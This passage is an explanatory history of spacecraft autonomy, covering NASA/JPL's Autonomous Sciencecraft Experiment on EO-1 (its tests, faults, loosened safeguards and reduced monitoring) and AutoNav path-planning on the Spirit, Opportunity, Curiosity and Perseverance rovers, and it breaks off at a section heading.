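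The tests are also weak evidence of the detectors' accuracy, because the agreement required ASE to act on a detector's result but didn't require the result to be correct. On 25 March, ASE used its heat detector to decide whether to delete a picture of Lake Mendota, which scientists wanted to observe as it froze. The detector found no hot spots, as expected. Three of the five successes in editing data involved lakes or sea ice, where a detector built for lava had very little to find. The other two involved the volcano Mount Erebus. The tests showed that ASE would act on the detector's result, but the three easy ones showed almost nothing about whether the detector would be right in a harder case.

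It is also unclear how many of these five deletions were real. JPL describes the dummy activity only for the cloud tests, and the log lists each of the five simply as a successful "file delete". But the agreed evidence for an editing test included the original picture, so the picture presumably reached the ground even when ASE decided to discard it. If so, ASE passed its data-editing test without permanently deleting any of the pictures that counted toward it.

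### What the ground tests had missed

The flights revealed two timing errors. One appeared in the first imaging tests, when the instruments began collecting data several seconds after ASE sent the command, a serious delay for an eight-second scene. The instrument simulator on the ground had responded sooner. After several more flights showed the same delay, the engineers changed SCL to send the command earlier.

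The other error was in the estimated running time of the science detectors, which CASPER needed so it could leave room in the schedule for each analysis. The team had tried the detectors on workstations far faster than the satellite's processor. The flight testbed had the right processor but no real recorder to supply the data, so the team put a best guess into CASPER's model and corrected it after the flights.

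Shadow operation could have exposed the second error but not the first. A detector takes just as long to run on the satellite whether or not anyone acts on its result, but the delay in the instruments showed up only when they carried out a real command. A team that had insisted on shadow operation until everything looked right would still have met this delay on the first live flight.

A ground test could also raise a false alarm. In several tests of a downlink, the testbed's copy of the satellite's main processor restarted when ASE sent its commands, which had never happened during the mission. ASE's commands matched those EO-1 normally used. The engineers eventually produced the same restart with commands sent from the ground, without ASE, and concluded that the testbed was at fault. They went ahead with the flight, and the downlink worked.

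### From experiment to main system

After May 2004, the team kept ASE's abilities much the same but let it run for longer. Later that year, in *Realtime Decision Making on EO-1 Using Onboard Science Analysis*, Sherwood, Chien and colleagues reported more than 13 tests in which a detector's result triggered another picture, and more than 150 pictures that ASE had planned. Their next aim was seven days of continuous control, with over 100 pictures and 50 ground contacts. The milestone for September 2004 is a run of 100 hours, just over four days. Longer runs are a harder test because each plan has to leave the satellite in a suitable condition for the next, whereas after a short run the team could reset the processor and start again.

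JPL's summary dates ASE's adoption as EO-1's main operations system to November 2004, but the body of its report gives January 2005 as the start of full-time use. The first date may mark the decision and the second its completion. By mid-November, operators were already sending ASE a file of requests every day. Chien and colleagues had earlier listed "January 2005+" as the end of ASE's operations, so the experiment became permanent at about the time it was due to finish.

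ASE took on this role without the usual approval. JPL acknowledges that nobody had intended the software to run the satellite around the clock, and that it had therefore not gone through the full set of tests typical for operational software. By July 2005, its record in use and further testing had led JPL to consider it as mature and reliable as typical operational software. Part of the evidence for its reliability therefore came from running the satellite, after EO-1's managers had already given it that job. Giving it the job first was easier to justify on a satellite that had already met its original goals and still had its own fault protection.

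EO-1's yearly operating costs fell from $3.6 million in the 2005 financial year to $1.6 million in 2006, and the mission manager attributed about half of the reduction to ASE. The software also helped the team build new schedules within hours when hardware problems disabled two ground stations that normally handled over half of EO-1's contacts. Part of the savings came from needing fewer people to prepare commands. Operators could still shut ASE down during a contact, but withdrawing its authority for long was probably harder because people would have had to take over its work.

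By 8 August 2005, ASE had added about 2,700 pictures and 1,000 downlinks to its validation runs, but only about 300 changes of target and 107 cases of data editing. It therefore had a much longer record of scheduling, where the team had many checks, than of judging pictures, where the team had few. JPL also claims that ASE increased the scientific return from each downlink more than a hundredfold. The figure comes from dividing the 97,350 megabytes that the satellite collected on volcanoes, ice and floods by the 837 megabytes that ASE selected to send down. It measures how much data ASE left out, and would be the same even if some of that data had been worth having.

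## What faults did to the software's authority on EO-1

Faults stopped ASE at least five times between November 2003 and May 2005, for days or weeks at a time. EO-1's managers put it back in control each time, and the engineers' accounts include no case in which the managers first reduced what it was allowed to do.

### About 25 anomalies

JPL counted about 25 anomalies on the satellite over some 22 months to July 2005, and four of them lost scenes. ASE had taken over 3,000 pictures by then, so there was roughly one anomaly for every 120 pictures. About half of the pictures came after April 2005, so the average doesn't show how fast ASE's work was growing. The count also gives the February 2005 fault that lost 11 scenes the same weight as a rejected command that did no harm.

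JPL sorts the anomalies into four types:

- **Modelling errors**, where CASPER or SCL had a wrong description of the satellite. In July 2004, SCL refused to start a downlink because the transmitter's voltage and current were not at the required level. In reality those readings meant nothing until the transmitter was on. Operators started the downlink by hand.
- **Software errors**, the ordinary programming mistakes of any large project.
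- **Operator errors**. In November 2004, one procedure put the day's requests at one memory address and another copied them from a different address. CASPER received random data, rejected them and kept its existing plan.
- **Hardware faults**, which are rare on spacecraft and which the ASE team chose not to concentrate on.

Of the 14 anomalies JPL describes in detail, it labels six as software errors, five as modelling errors and three as operator errors, although it calls modelling errors the most common type.

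Several of these errors arose because the ground testbeds were poor copies of the satellite. The simulated transmitter always showed the voltage of one that was already on, so SCL's mistaken rule passed every test. In September 2003, one of EO-1's cameras rejected a command because of a field that the simulated camera didn't check. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues explain in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that EO-1's builders had done most of their testing on the spacecraft itself before launch, so the mission had only one small testbed. ASE paid several hundred thousand dollars for three better ones. The first took six months to arrive and the last took a year to work fully, and they were still much less realistic than the testbeds of NASA's Mars missions.

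Anomalies were more frequent after new releases of the software. A full release took three weeks to upload and days to check out, so the team installed only four in about 18 months. Having so few releases probably made the anomalies cluster more after each one, because each release introduced many changes at once.

Most anomalies did not cost ASE its authority, since operators could nearly always find a way around the problem. These five did:

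| Date | Fault | What stopped ASE | When it was running again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2003 | The recorder switched off during a picture | The satellite's fault responses | 8 January 2004 |
| 7 April 2004 | A buffer overflowed after a routine command from the ground | A restart of the recorder's processor | After several days |
| 7 February 2005 | A new feature overwrote CASPER's memory | A restart of the recorder's processor | By 21 February |
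| 21 February 2005 | CASPER deleted every scene in its plan | Operators | By 2 May |
| 2 May 2005 | CASPER stopped while reading a file that new ground software had deleted | Operators | By 19 June |

ASE may have resumed before the last three return dates, which are days when JPL records it working again. The stops also interrupted ASE's operation after January 2005, although it is described as running full time from then. In April 2005, Chien and colleagues reported that its longest continuous run was three weeks.

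### The recorder shutdown of November 2003

ASE's first attempt to take a picture failed while the satellite was out of contact. The engineers later worked out what had happened:

1. The instruments were sending data to the recorder, and ASE was running on the recorder's processor. In ground tests, the processor had been 80 per cent busy toward the end of a recording. In flight it reached 100 per cent.
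2. One of ASE's tasks had a higher priority than the "memory scrub", a housekeeping program that works its way through the computer's memory. The scrub got no processor time for more than eight seconds.
3. The recorder's original software treated the scrub as critical, so the processor restarted in the middle of the recording.
4. A monitor on the satellite's main processor detected the restart and switched the recorder off.

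The loss of power also destroyed most of the evidence. According to *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005), ASE kept its detailed logs in a part of working memory set aside as a disk. The satellite lost these logs and the ASE software when the power went off.

The engineers couldn't reproduce the fault on a testbed. The ASE developers and EO-1's operators agreed to analyse the telemetry, repeat the run on the ground under different conditions, and check certain fault responses. If they still had no explanation after three weeks, they would continue flight tests anyway, but would photograph a ground station so that the satellite would be in contact and sending live telemetry if the recorder failed again.

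The engineers found the cause after two and a half weeks by reading the flight software's code. The available documentation did not mention the eight-second limit, and nobody had expected one. The scrub has to pass through memory a certain number of times a day, but a pause of several seconds does no harm. The engineers therefore changed the response so that the satellite would log an error and leave the recorder on. ASE flew again on 8 January, seven weeks after the fault.

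This repair gave ASE more freedom by loosening EO-1's own fault protection. That was reasonable, since the old limit was much stricter than the scrub required. Other repairs also removed checks. After the failed downlink of July 2004, the engineers deleted SCL's voltage and current rule. In January 2005, operators switched on the transmitter by hand for an unscheduled contact. CASPER's model did not allow a plan to switch on a transmitter that was already on, so CASPER deleted the next contact. The engineers removed that rule too, a change JPL calls "not ideal" but harmless.

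Speed was another reason to remove checks. *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, by Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, reports that SCL began with a much larger set of safety rules, which the team cut because checking them delayed urgent commands. Flight experience thus led the team to remove some safeguards as well as correct others, and in mid-2005 the limits on ASE were in some places looser than those its designers had started with.

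### The overwritten memory of early 2005

The second long investigation followed a new release. JPL dates the fault to 7 February 2005, while Chien and colleagues put it in January. CASPER crashed while the satellite had nothing scheduled and was again out of contact. A fault response restarted the recorder's processor. The restart removed ASE, and EO-1 went back to following command sequences from the ground.

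The team agreed to analyse the telemetry, try to reproduce the crash, and examine all the code the release had added or changed. This time the operators suggested a limit of two weeks. They were comfortable with ASE after about a year of successful operation and 800 pictures.

A review of the new code revealed the cause of the crash, which the telemetry hadn't explained and the testbed hadn't reproduced. The release included a program that wrote a short summary of the heat detector's results, and the engineers had mistakenly given it a memory address that belonged to the planner, CASPER. Each summary overwrote part of CASPER's data, and the crash occurred when CASPER later tried to use that data. The team had tested the summary program on the ground but missed the error because the testbed had no real recorder to supply valid science data. The engineers corrected the address with a patch.

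### Resuming without a diagnosis

Both agreements allowed ASE to resume work even if a serious fault remained unexplained. The engineers found both causes, the one in 2003 with half a week to spare, so the rule was never needed. There is therefore no evidence of how well it works, and it can be judged only on the reasons for it.

The main reason for flying again without first reproducing a fault is that a suspension with no end date tends to last. Nobody has to decide to continue it, and whoever proposes ending it takes the blame for what follows. Neither fault could be reproduced on the ground, so ASE might never have flown again if the team had insisted on reproducing one first. Flying could also help the investigation, because a picture of the ground station in 2003 would have given the engineers the live telemetry they lacked. Another fault would probably have done little harm, because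 ASE ran on a separate processor on a satellite that had already met its goals.

The rule's weakness is that past success can substitute for a diagnosis. In 2005 that success was partly irrelevant, because almost all of the 800 pictures came from earlier releases, which did not contain the faulty program. Suppose a satellite takes 800 pictures with unchanged software and a certain fault never appears. If each picture carries the same independent risk, one can be 95 per cent confident that the fault affects fewer than about one picture in 270. If the satellite has taken only 20 pictures since an update, that limit rises to about one picture in seven.

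An unexplained fault may also do something worse the next time. In 2005, the overwritten data made CASPER crash, which was fairly safe because the satellite returned to ground control. But a summary could in principle have replaced a number, such as the amount of free storage, with another valid number, and CASPER would have continued planning with the wrong figure. SCL might or might not have caught the resulting mistakes. The team could judge the danger of a repeat only from what had happened the first time.

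These points suggest that the conditions under which the software returns to service matter more than the date, though they don't make the rule a bad one. The 2003 plan was good because ground controllers could have watched the next test as it happened. The equivalent in 2005 would have been to resume with the release's new features switched off, so that the 800 pictures were evidence about the software actually running. Chien and colleagues mention no such condition. A deadline that shortens as confidence grows could also, after enough good years, leave no time to investigate a fault.

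Finding and patching the cause of a fault did not always prevent a similar one. In the February 2005 fault, CASPER deleted every scene after it tried to separate two overlapping observations. The engineers traced the problem and patched the scheduling program. In June, CASPER again mishandled two overlapping observations, which led to the open-cover fault that SCL caught, and the engineers patched the program a second time.

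### Less testing and less watching

The team had planned to test every version of ASE in large numbers of simulated runs. According to Chien and colleagues, this was invaluable for the early versions, but for later ones it took months of work "for little payoff". Money was short, so the team began to test only what had changed. When a release added new ways of calibrating an instrument, for example, the engineers designed tests for that part of the model and did not repeat the other tests.

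Testing only the changes is risky because a change can damage something that hasn't changed, as the heat summaries did to CASPER. But a full repeat of the old tests would probably have missed this fault too, because the testbed still had no recorder. The narrower approach also helped afterwards, since the list of changes was a list of possible causes. It offered less protection in May 2005, when CASPER was stopped by a change in the ground software, which had started deleting old files from the satellite automatically. A tester looking only at what was new on board would have had no reason to test that change.

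The engineers also had to decide when to repair a fault. They could ask operators to work around it, which added work and chances for human error. They could patch the software in orbit, which might introduce another fault, or wait for the next release and use the workaround until then. Changing a model was much easier than changing code, because it only required uploading a file and restarting ASE. That ease was a good reason to put as much knowledge as possible in the models, but it also made it easy to delete a troublesome rule.

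Over the same period, the team monitored ASE less closely. At first it followed every detail. Later it watched ASE about as closely as operators watch ordinary flight software, and by 2005 it was moving toward "lights out" operation, with nobody on duty for much of the time. With fewer people watching the telemetry, software had to do more of the collecting and forwarding. This change matters most for faults that leave the satellite healthy, such as CASPER's deletion of scenes in February 2005.

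Over these years, ASE's developers and EO-1's operators partly exchanged attitudes. Some developers became strongly averse to risk, while the operators were often more willing to use the software aggressively. Chien and colleagues link this to the long periods JPL's developers spent working alongside the operators at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Other reasons are also plausible. The developers knew the faults from their work on the software, and JPL thought losing EO-1 because of ASE would be a huge setback for autonomy on all spacecraft, while the operators benefited from the software every day.

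EO-1's operators proposed the shorter deadline in 2005, although operators would normally be expected to restrain people who want to try new software on their satellite. By then, any restraint had to come largely from the developers who had built the software, which was awkward for oversight.

### What the savings did to the off switch

JPL credited ASE with about $1 million of EO-1's yearly saving. Sherwood and colleagues report that labour costs fell from $2.5 million to $1.0 million, and credit both ASE and automation on the ground. The two accounts may cover different parts of the budget, but in both the cost fell by more than half.

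Operators could turn ASE off as easily after the cut as before it, but to do without it for long, the mission would have had to find and train people to prepare commands again. If an operator cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure), a saving of $1 million would correspond to five such people. Scientists had also come to depend on ASE, because requests made only two days ahead, rare under manual planning, had become common.

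The mission could, however, have returned to automated planning on the ground rather than to plans made by hand. EO-1 also had ASPEN, the ground-based planner from which the engineers had developed CASPER, and in the summer of 2003 the satellite had already flown plans that software on the ground had made and people could check. Returning to that arrangement would have kept much of the saving, but the satellite would have lost the ability to react between contacts. The smaller staff therefore made it hard to withdraw automation altogether, but rather less hard to withdraw onboard decision authority.

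EO-1's record doesn't test this, because all five stops in the table happened while the mission still had its larger budget. The anomalies JPL describes end in June 2005, and the cheaper 2006 financial year began that October.

### Until the fuel ran out

ASE kept its job for the rest of the mission. By 2006, as Sherwood, Chien and colleagues (2006), in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*, report, it had taken over 4,000 pictures since its validation runs and had responded to its own analysis with another observation over 400 times. EO-1 had also become part of a "sensorweb", a network in which other satellites and instruments on the ground could prompt it to take a picture. A typical request went through these steps:

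1. Software on the ground examined data from another source, such as a satellite that watches for volcanic heat, and issued an alert.
2. A second program compared the alert with lists of events that scientists had said they wanted to follow. If it found a match, it created a request.
3. ASPEN fitted the request into EO-1's schedule according to its priority, and the ground station sent it up.
4. ASE took the picture if it could. It might have to refuse, for instance because it had already given the time to an observation of its own.

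People wrote the lists and set the priorities, but nobody had to approve each picture. Most of the new authority was on the ground rather than onboard, although it removed the same human step. According to NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*, a 2019 summary, the network processed over 100,000 alerts and obtained thousands of scenes with no human intervention. Over 35 per cent of the volcano pictures it triggered showed active heat, more than 100 times the rate for the MODIS instrument, which observes continuously. The comparison favours the network because MODIS observes everything, and an expert choosing targets by hand would also have done much better than MODIS.

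EO-1 could also work closer to its limits, and take 33 per cent more scenes, after engineers improved ASPEN's predictions of Hyperion's temperature and checked them against measurements. They could relax the limit because they understood the hardware better, which is a stronger reason than a long run without accidents. The processor remained slow to the end, so ASE could run a more advanced method of identifying minerals in images only as a demonstration.

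NASA planned to switch off EO-1 on 30 March 2017 because the satellite was out of fuel. ASE had operated it since 2004, taken over 67,000 pictures and issued about 3 million commands. These totals come without a count of anomalies, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate to compare with the one from 2005. According to NASA, the planning system controlled all the satellite's activities except manoeuvres and orbit burns, which people controlled for all 13 years.

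## Self-driving on Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity

ASE controlled EO-1 from day to day until operators switched it off, whereas AutoNav controlled a Mars rover only for the parts of a drive that the rover's drivers assigned to it. The drivers, JPL engineers who write a rover's driving commands, decided those parts before each drive. For most of the distance that Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity covered, the drivers chose the route themselves.

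### How the early AutoNav chose a path

AutoNav measured the ground with stereo cameras, which take two pictures from slightly different positions. A nearby rock shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, so software can calculate how far away it is. Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone (2007), in *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, describe the version on Spirit and Opportunity. It worked in a cycle:

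1. The rover takes a pair of pictures and shrinks them to 256 by 256 pixels.
2. It matches points between the two pictures, calculates their distances, and sorts them into a grid of 20-centimetre squares.
3. Around each square it fits a flat disc 2.6 metres wide, slightly more than the space the rover needs to turn on the spot. It measures the disc's slope, the roughness of the ground and the largest step. Typical limits were 20 degrees, 7 centimetres and 20 centimetres.
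4. It turns each measurement into a safety score from 0 to 255 and gives the square the lowest of the three.
5. It scores 96 possible short paths, most of them arcs to the left or right, by adding up the weighted scores of the squares each one touches. It then favours paths that lead toward the goal and need little change of steering.
6. It drives the best path for at most a metre and a half or two, and starts again. If no path is good enough, it looks in the opposite direction, and if there is none there either, it ends the drive.

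Suppose a patch of ground slopes at 10 degrees, has 2 centimetres of roughness and contains a 15-centimetre step. If perfect ground scores 255 and ground at the limit scores 0, the patch gets 128 for slope, 182 for roughness and 64 for the step. AutoNav records the lowest of the three, 64. Averaging them would give 125, which would rate a patch with a nearly impassable step about the same as a moderate slope.

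All three measurements describe the shape of the ground. Loose sand can be quite flat, so AutoNav could not recognise it, though people often could. On sol 339, Spirit drove through a mixture of fine sand and stones, and a potato-sized rock jammed in one of its wheels. The drivers needed a week to get it out. When Spirit reached similar ground over 100 sols later, they told it to check for slipping. It stopped after detecting more than 90 per cent slip, with two more rocks about to fall into its wheels, and the drivers looked for another route. The drivers had learned from a single example, whereas a change to the onboard software took between a few months and a year to develop, test and upload.

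Human judgement also had limits. On sol 399, Spirit made no progress on a 16-degree slope. A few metres further on, it slipped by only 20 per cent on a steeper slope, although nobody could see a difference between the two surfaces.

### Who chose the path in each mode

AutoNav was one of several driving modes. Curiosity had four, and Spirit and Opportunity had close equivalents:

| Mode | Who chose the path | What the rover did about a rock in the way |
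|---|---|---|
| Directed | People | Did not look for it |
| Guarded | People | Stopped |
| Keep-out avoidance | The rover | Did not look for it, but steered around areas people had marked |
| AutoNav | The rover | Steered around it |

In directed driving, which the drivers also called blind driving, the rover still stopped if its tilt or motor current passed a limit, but it could detect a hazard only by driving onto it.

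Guarded driving gave the rover only the authority to refuse a commanded move. The drivers of Spirit and Opportunity needed it because no camera could see the ground beneath the rover, where the instrument arm might have to work the next sol. The rover therefore had to photograph its parking place from a short distance away and then drive onto it. After a stretch of AutoNav, the drivers could not know in advance where the rover would be, so they could not be sure that the last metre or two would be clear. They commanded the move anyway and let the rover refuse it. On sol 147, this kept Spirit from driving into a rock.

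Visual odometry is a separate function, although engineers often count it as autonomy. It measures how far the rover has moved by tracking ground features from one pair of pictures to the next. Without it, a rover estimates distance by counting wheel turns, which is inaccurate whenever the wheels slip. On sol 709, Curiosity's wheels turned far enough for 2 metres but the rover moved 0.54 metres, a slip of 73 per cent. Visual odometry can detect slip and stop a drive, but it doesn't choose a path or identify rocks.

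The distinction between using visual odometry and choosing a path matters for any claim about how autonomous a rover was. Rankin, Maimone and colleagues report in *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years* that Curiosity used some form of visual odometry for over 88 per cent of its driving, which they present as a choice to benefit from onboard autonomy. The rover chose its own path for only a few per cent of its driving.

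### The limits on a drive

In every driving mode, the drivers set limits on each drive, resetting many of them each time. They simulated the drive on a three-dimensional model of the terrain, noted the most extreme values the rover was expected to encounter, and set the limits slightly beyond them. Curiosity can tilt 45 degrees without tipping over, and its usual limit was 30 degrees. On sol 472, the simulation predicted a tilt of no more than 8 degrees, so the drivers set the limit at 12. The rover reached 12.3 degrees and stopped. It was in no danger of tipping, but the ground differed from the model used to plan the drive.

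Curiosity normally stopped if it measured 60 per cent slip once or 40 per cent twice in a row, but its drivers could loosen these limits. On sol 2086 it stopped at 64.8 per cent, with a steep rock under one wheel. On sol 2087 the drivers raised the single-measurement limit to 90 per cent and tried again, but the rover slipped by 98.7 per cent and did not move forward. Two sols later it backed up a metre and drove around the rock.

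The drivers drew keep-out zones around hazards that the software could not detect, such as sand, and keep-in zones around ground they trusted. The rover ended the drive if its next step would cross a boundary. The zones were only as reliable as the rover's estimate of its position, so drivers usually combined them with visual odometry on slopes.

A time limit ended the drive early enough for the rover to take its pictures and transmit them. This was often the normal way for an AutoNav drive to end, since the drivers set a distant goal and let the rover get as far as it could. Time limits caused 26 of the 29 early stops that Curiosity's drivers had predicted.

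AutoNav did not account for limits on the rover's heading when it chose a path, because it had no information about them. The drivers set these limits to catch slip that turns the rover, which happens especially when the wheels on one side slip more than those on the other. On sol 683, AutoNav turned Curiosity to avoid an obstacle, which broke a heading limit and ended the drive.

In its first seven years, Curiosity attempted 738 drives, and 116 of them ended early or never started. Mobility limits accounted for 63 of these, and the other 53 had causes such as time limits, an unstowed arm or an instrument in use. Curiosity still covered 91.7 per cent of the distance it attempted, so the mobility limits reduced its progress fairly little. Rankin and colleagues consider the loss acceptable for keeping the rover in working order.

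### From first drives to unknown ground

NASA's first Mars rover, Sojourner, could already avoid hazards by itself in 1997. Biesiadecki and colleagues cite Sojourner's engineers, who thought the operators greatly underused this ability, partly out of general caution.

The drivers of Spirit and Opportunity found a use for AutoNav within months of landing. On sol 109, they sent Spirit over the edge of a crater rim, beyond a horizon 50 metres away. They had no pictures of the far side, so they could not have planned a path there. Later pictures confirmed that AutoNav had steered the rover around large rocks on slopes of up to 9 degrees. AutoNav also helped Opportunity recover from unexpected hollows. From April 2004, the rover could stop when its suspension bent too far, a sign that it had driven into one. It then backed up several metres and continued with AutoNav, which could detect hollows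 that the drivers' pictures had missed.

The engineers also learned from these first drives that AutoNav made better maps from images with twice the resolution of the 128 by 128 pixel ones they had mostly used to develop it on Earth. The wide-angle cameras low on Spirit's body worked well at its rocky site. At Opportunity's site, the soil was so fine-grained that images from the same type of cameras showed too little detail 4 metres ahead for AutoNav to match the left and right views. The engineers switched Opportunity to the narrower-angle cameras on its mast, which let it map the ground but showed less of the area on either side of an obstacle, making it harder for the rover to steer around one.

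By May 2005, the two rovers together had driven more than 2,700 metres with AutoNav, and Biesiadecki and colleagues report that it had kept both rovers safe. By then, the drivers routinely handled long drives across plains by driving blind as far as the pictures showed safe ground, then switching to AutoNav. On sols 383 to 385, Opportunity drove 106 metres blind and then 284 metres with AutoNav, setting a record at the time for a long drive on the plains.

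AutoNav's biggest weakness was that it could get stuck in dead ends. It planned only a few metres ahead and preferred paths toward the goal, so if a curved row of rocks lay between the rover and the goal, it kept steering the rover back into the curve. Engineers had already added a check that ended a drive if the wheels covered much more distance than the rover advanced. In mid-2006 they uploaded a better solution, a route planner called Field D\*. It keeps a larger map of the ground the rover has seen, finds the best route to the goal across that map, and revises the route when new pictures change the map. The rover could now turn back and go around the rocks, though people still set its goal and limits.

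Neither Biesiadecki and colleagues nor Rankin and colleagues report any true shadow operation of AutoNav. A partial version was possible, because a rover could map and rate the terrain during a directed drive, and people could have compared its ratings with their own. Like CASPER's planning, AutoNav's choice of route would have been harder to test this way, because the rover would have taken its next pictures from the drivers' path, not AutoNav's.

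Curiosity's drivers mostly used directed driving for the first 200 sols, since the rover had landed near plenty of interesting rocks. Then a memory fault forced a switch to the backup computer, which used a different set of cameras. The stored description of these cameras had a small error that varied with temperature, and the rover could not use AutoNav, guarded driving or visual odometry until sol 335, after engineers had corrected the error. In the first trial, in August 2013, the rover plotted part of a drive itself, but only within an area that operators had already judged safe, according to JPL's *NASA's Mars Curiosity Debuts Autonomous Navigation*. The following week, on 27 August, it used AutoNav to drive onto ground that nobody could confirm as safe beforehand. *Mars Rover Curiosity Drives Solo for First Time* (2013) gives the date as sol 376.

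In the first of these trials, AutoNav made real choices, but a bad one could do little harm. The second trial lacked that protection. Curiosity's engineers expanded AutoNav's authority in these two steps, more quickly than was done on EO-1, but they could rely on nine years of experience with AutoNav on earlier rovers.

### Opportunity in the sand

On sol 446, in late April 2005, Opportunity dug itself into a sand ripple until its wheels were more than half buried. Its drivers needed over five weeks to free it. Before that day, none of the many ripples at the site had caused trouble.

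The rover was most likely in directed mode. Biesiadecki and colleagues do not name the mode, and Rankin and colleagues say only that the rover had made some 45 metres of commanded motion. But the drivers' routine at the time was to start with 30 to 60 metres of blind driving, continue blind under stricter suspension limits, and use AutoNav last. Driving 45 metres takes about 22 minutes at directed speed and would have taken at least an hour and a quarter with AutoNav.

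AutoNav would probably not have prevented the entrapment. It judged terrain only by shape, and the ripple's shape was not hazardous. It also measured distance by counting wheel turns, so it would not have detected that the rover had stopped moving unless visual odometry was running as well. The entrapment is therefore poor evidence either for or against onboard path choice.

The changes that followed dealt with slip and did not alter how the rovers chose their paths. Since then, JPL's drivers have relied on visual odometry as their main protection against the wheels digging in. Engineers also gave Spirit and Opportunity a check on average motor current, which rises when the wheels work harder in sand. Curiosity has improved versions of both. In one mode, it measures its slip only every 20 metres, a distance engineers chose based on how deep they were willing to let the wheels sink. In another,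 it switches to constant measurement when its tilt, motor current, turning or slip suggests trouble.

On sol 672, Curiosity began to dig in while driving backwards. Its average motor current rose, triggering a slip measurement that stopped the drive. The drivers recovered the rover in one sol. However, the checks did not eliminate the danger of sand. Spirit sank into soft ground in May 2009, and its drivers had still not freed it after eight months of trying.

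### Why drivers used AutoNav so little

Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) puts the autonomous share of Curiosity's travels at about 6.2 per cent. But the rover's own engineers, Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, reported in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (2023) that Curiosity had driven 1,116.7 metres with AutoNav by April 2022. It had driven 21.3 kilometres in total by 2019, so the share in 2022 was at most 5.2 per cent. The 6.2 per cent figure may include guarded driving or refer to a later date.

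Opportunity's share was much the same. It drove 2.4 of its 45 kilometres autonomously over 14 years, according to *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023). AutoNav's share had once been far higher. By May 2005, Spirit and Opportunity had driven 2,700 metres with it, probably over a quarter of their combined distance. Opportunity drove roughly 40 kilometres after that, and even if all 2.4 autonomous kilometres came from those later years, they would be only 6 per cent of that distance.

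**Slow computation** was the drivers' main explanation on the early rovers. Spirit and Opportunity had 20-megahertz processors, which often took two or three minutes to process one pair of pictures. Directed driving covered up to 124 metres an hour, AutoNav between 10 and 36, and AutoNav with visual odometry about 6. Power and temperature usually limited driving to an hour and a half to two hours per sol. Curiosity's processor was more than six times as fast, but its engineers used the extra speed to make better maps, with four pairs of pictures at each step instead of one or two, so the rover still paused for about two minutes at each step.

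AutoNav's low speed can't fully explain its small share of the distance driven, though. Suppose a rover like Spirit has two hours to drive, and people can see a safe path for the first 70 metres. Driving that path as directed takes 34 minutes. In the remaining 86 minutes, AutoNav adds 14 metres on rocky ground (17 per cent of the day's distance) or 52 metres on easy ground (42 per cent). If every drive had been like this, AutoNav's share would have been several times what it was.

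Most drives were much shorter. Curiosity's averaged 28.9 metres, which was often within the range where people could judge the ground from pictures. AutoNav was useful at the far end of a long drive, so a drive to a rock 20 metres away did not need it. The scientists often wanted to stop and use the arm, so they had little reason to ask for longer drives, and wheel damage also led the team to drive less far. Short drives probably explain more of the low figure than any fault in the software.

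*Assessing Mars Curiosity Rover Wheel Damage* (Rankin, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that engineers first saw an alarming rate of cracks in the wheels about 14 months into the mission. This was within about two months of AutoNav's first drive onto unknown ground. By sol 490, they regarded the damage as a threat to the mission. The cause was small, sharp rocks fixed in the ground, which AutoNav would drive straight over because it looked for steps of about 20 centimetres. Jennifer Trosper, who had worked on every NASA Mars rover, went as far as to say that Curiosity "couldn't AutoNav because of the wheel-wear issue", in JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover 'Takes the Wheel'* (2021).

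Curiosity's drivers kept using AutoNav after the wheel damage was discovered, but more carefully. On sol 665, the rover made its longest drive of the first seven years, 142.5 metres, and AutoNav chose the path for the last 25 metres. On sol 677, the drivers had set AutoNav's limits so conservatively that it rated a ridge as impassable, turned sharply to avoid it, came too close, and stopped 36.8 metres short of the goal. The drivers also came to prefer guarded driving for crossing small patches of unseen ground, partly because they did not want the rover to find a new path over rocks that might damage its wheels. Rankin and colleagues recorded three AutoNav stops for unsafe ground, all between sols 404 and 677, and five in guarded mode, all between sols 963 and 2095. These counts suggest a shift from letting the rover choose its path to letting it only stop on a path the drivers had chosen,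 but they don't show how often each mode was used.

In April 2017, the engineers approved a program that adjusts each wheel's speed to the ground and reduces the force on the wheel. Five years later, AutoNav's total was still only 1.1 kilometres. The program protected the wheels on sharp rocks but did not help AutoNav recognise those rocks. Wheel damage on Curiosity also can't explain why Opportunity's share was equally low.

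**Terrain** made visual odometry more useful than AutoNav. Spirit and Opportunity covered most of their distance on level ground but spent most of their time on slopes, where slipping was the main danger. Running AutoNav with visual odometry took about twice as long as running visual odometry alone, so the drivers marked the obstacles themselves and used the rover's time to measure slip. After Curiosity performed badly in rippled sand around sol 710, its drivers came to favour measuring slip at every step.

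**Driver preference** is hard to separate from these causes, because drivers had good reasons for most of what they preferred. They had trusted AutoNav with drives over the horizon, so they probably didn't distrust it in general. They also got faster at planning drives themselves. In the first months, planning 20 to 40 metres across the plains could take them ten hours. Later they planned over 100 metres in two to four hours, so AutoNav saved them less work than it would have at the start.

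AutoNav has chosen the path for most of the distance driven by Perseverance, which has a second computer for processing its pictures. This supports the view that speed was important, but Perseverance also has sturdier wheels and a mission that requires long drives, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

After August 2013, Curiosity's drivers could have let AutoNav choose the rover's path on almost any drive, but more than eight years later they had done so for little more than a kilometre. Its use stayed low for nearly all of that time, mostly for reasons unrelated to how well it had performed.

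## Self-driving on Perseverance

Up to December 2025, Perseverance chose its own path for about 75 per cent of its driving, against about 6 per cent for Curiosity. The change came early. The rover landed in February 2021 and made its first AutoNav drive by the start of July. By sol 210, that September, it had covered half of its distance autonomously, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars*. Perseverance's drivers had a different machine, and a longer record of success can't be the main reason they used AutoNav more, because AutoNav had added little more than a kilometre of driving on Curiosity in the years before.

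### Why engineers rebuilt AutoNav

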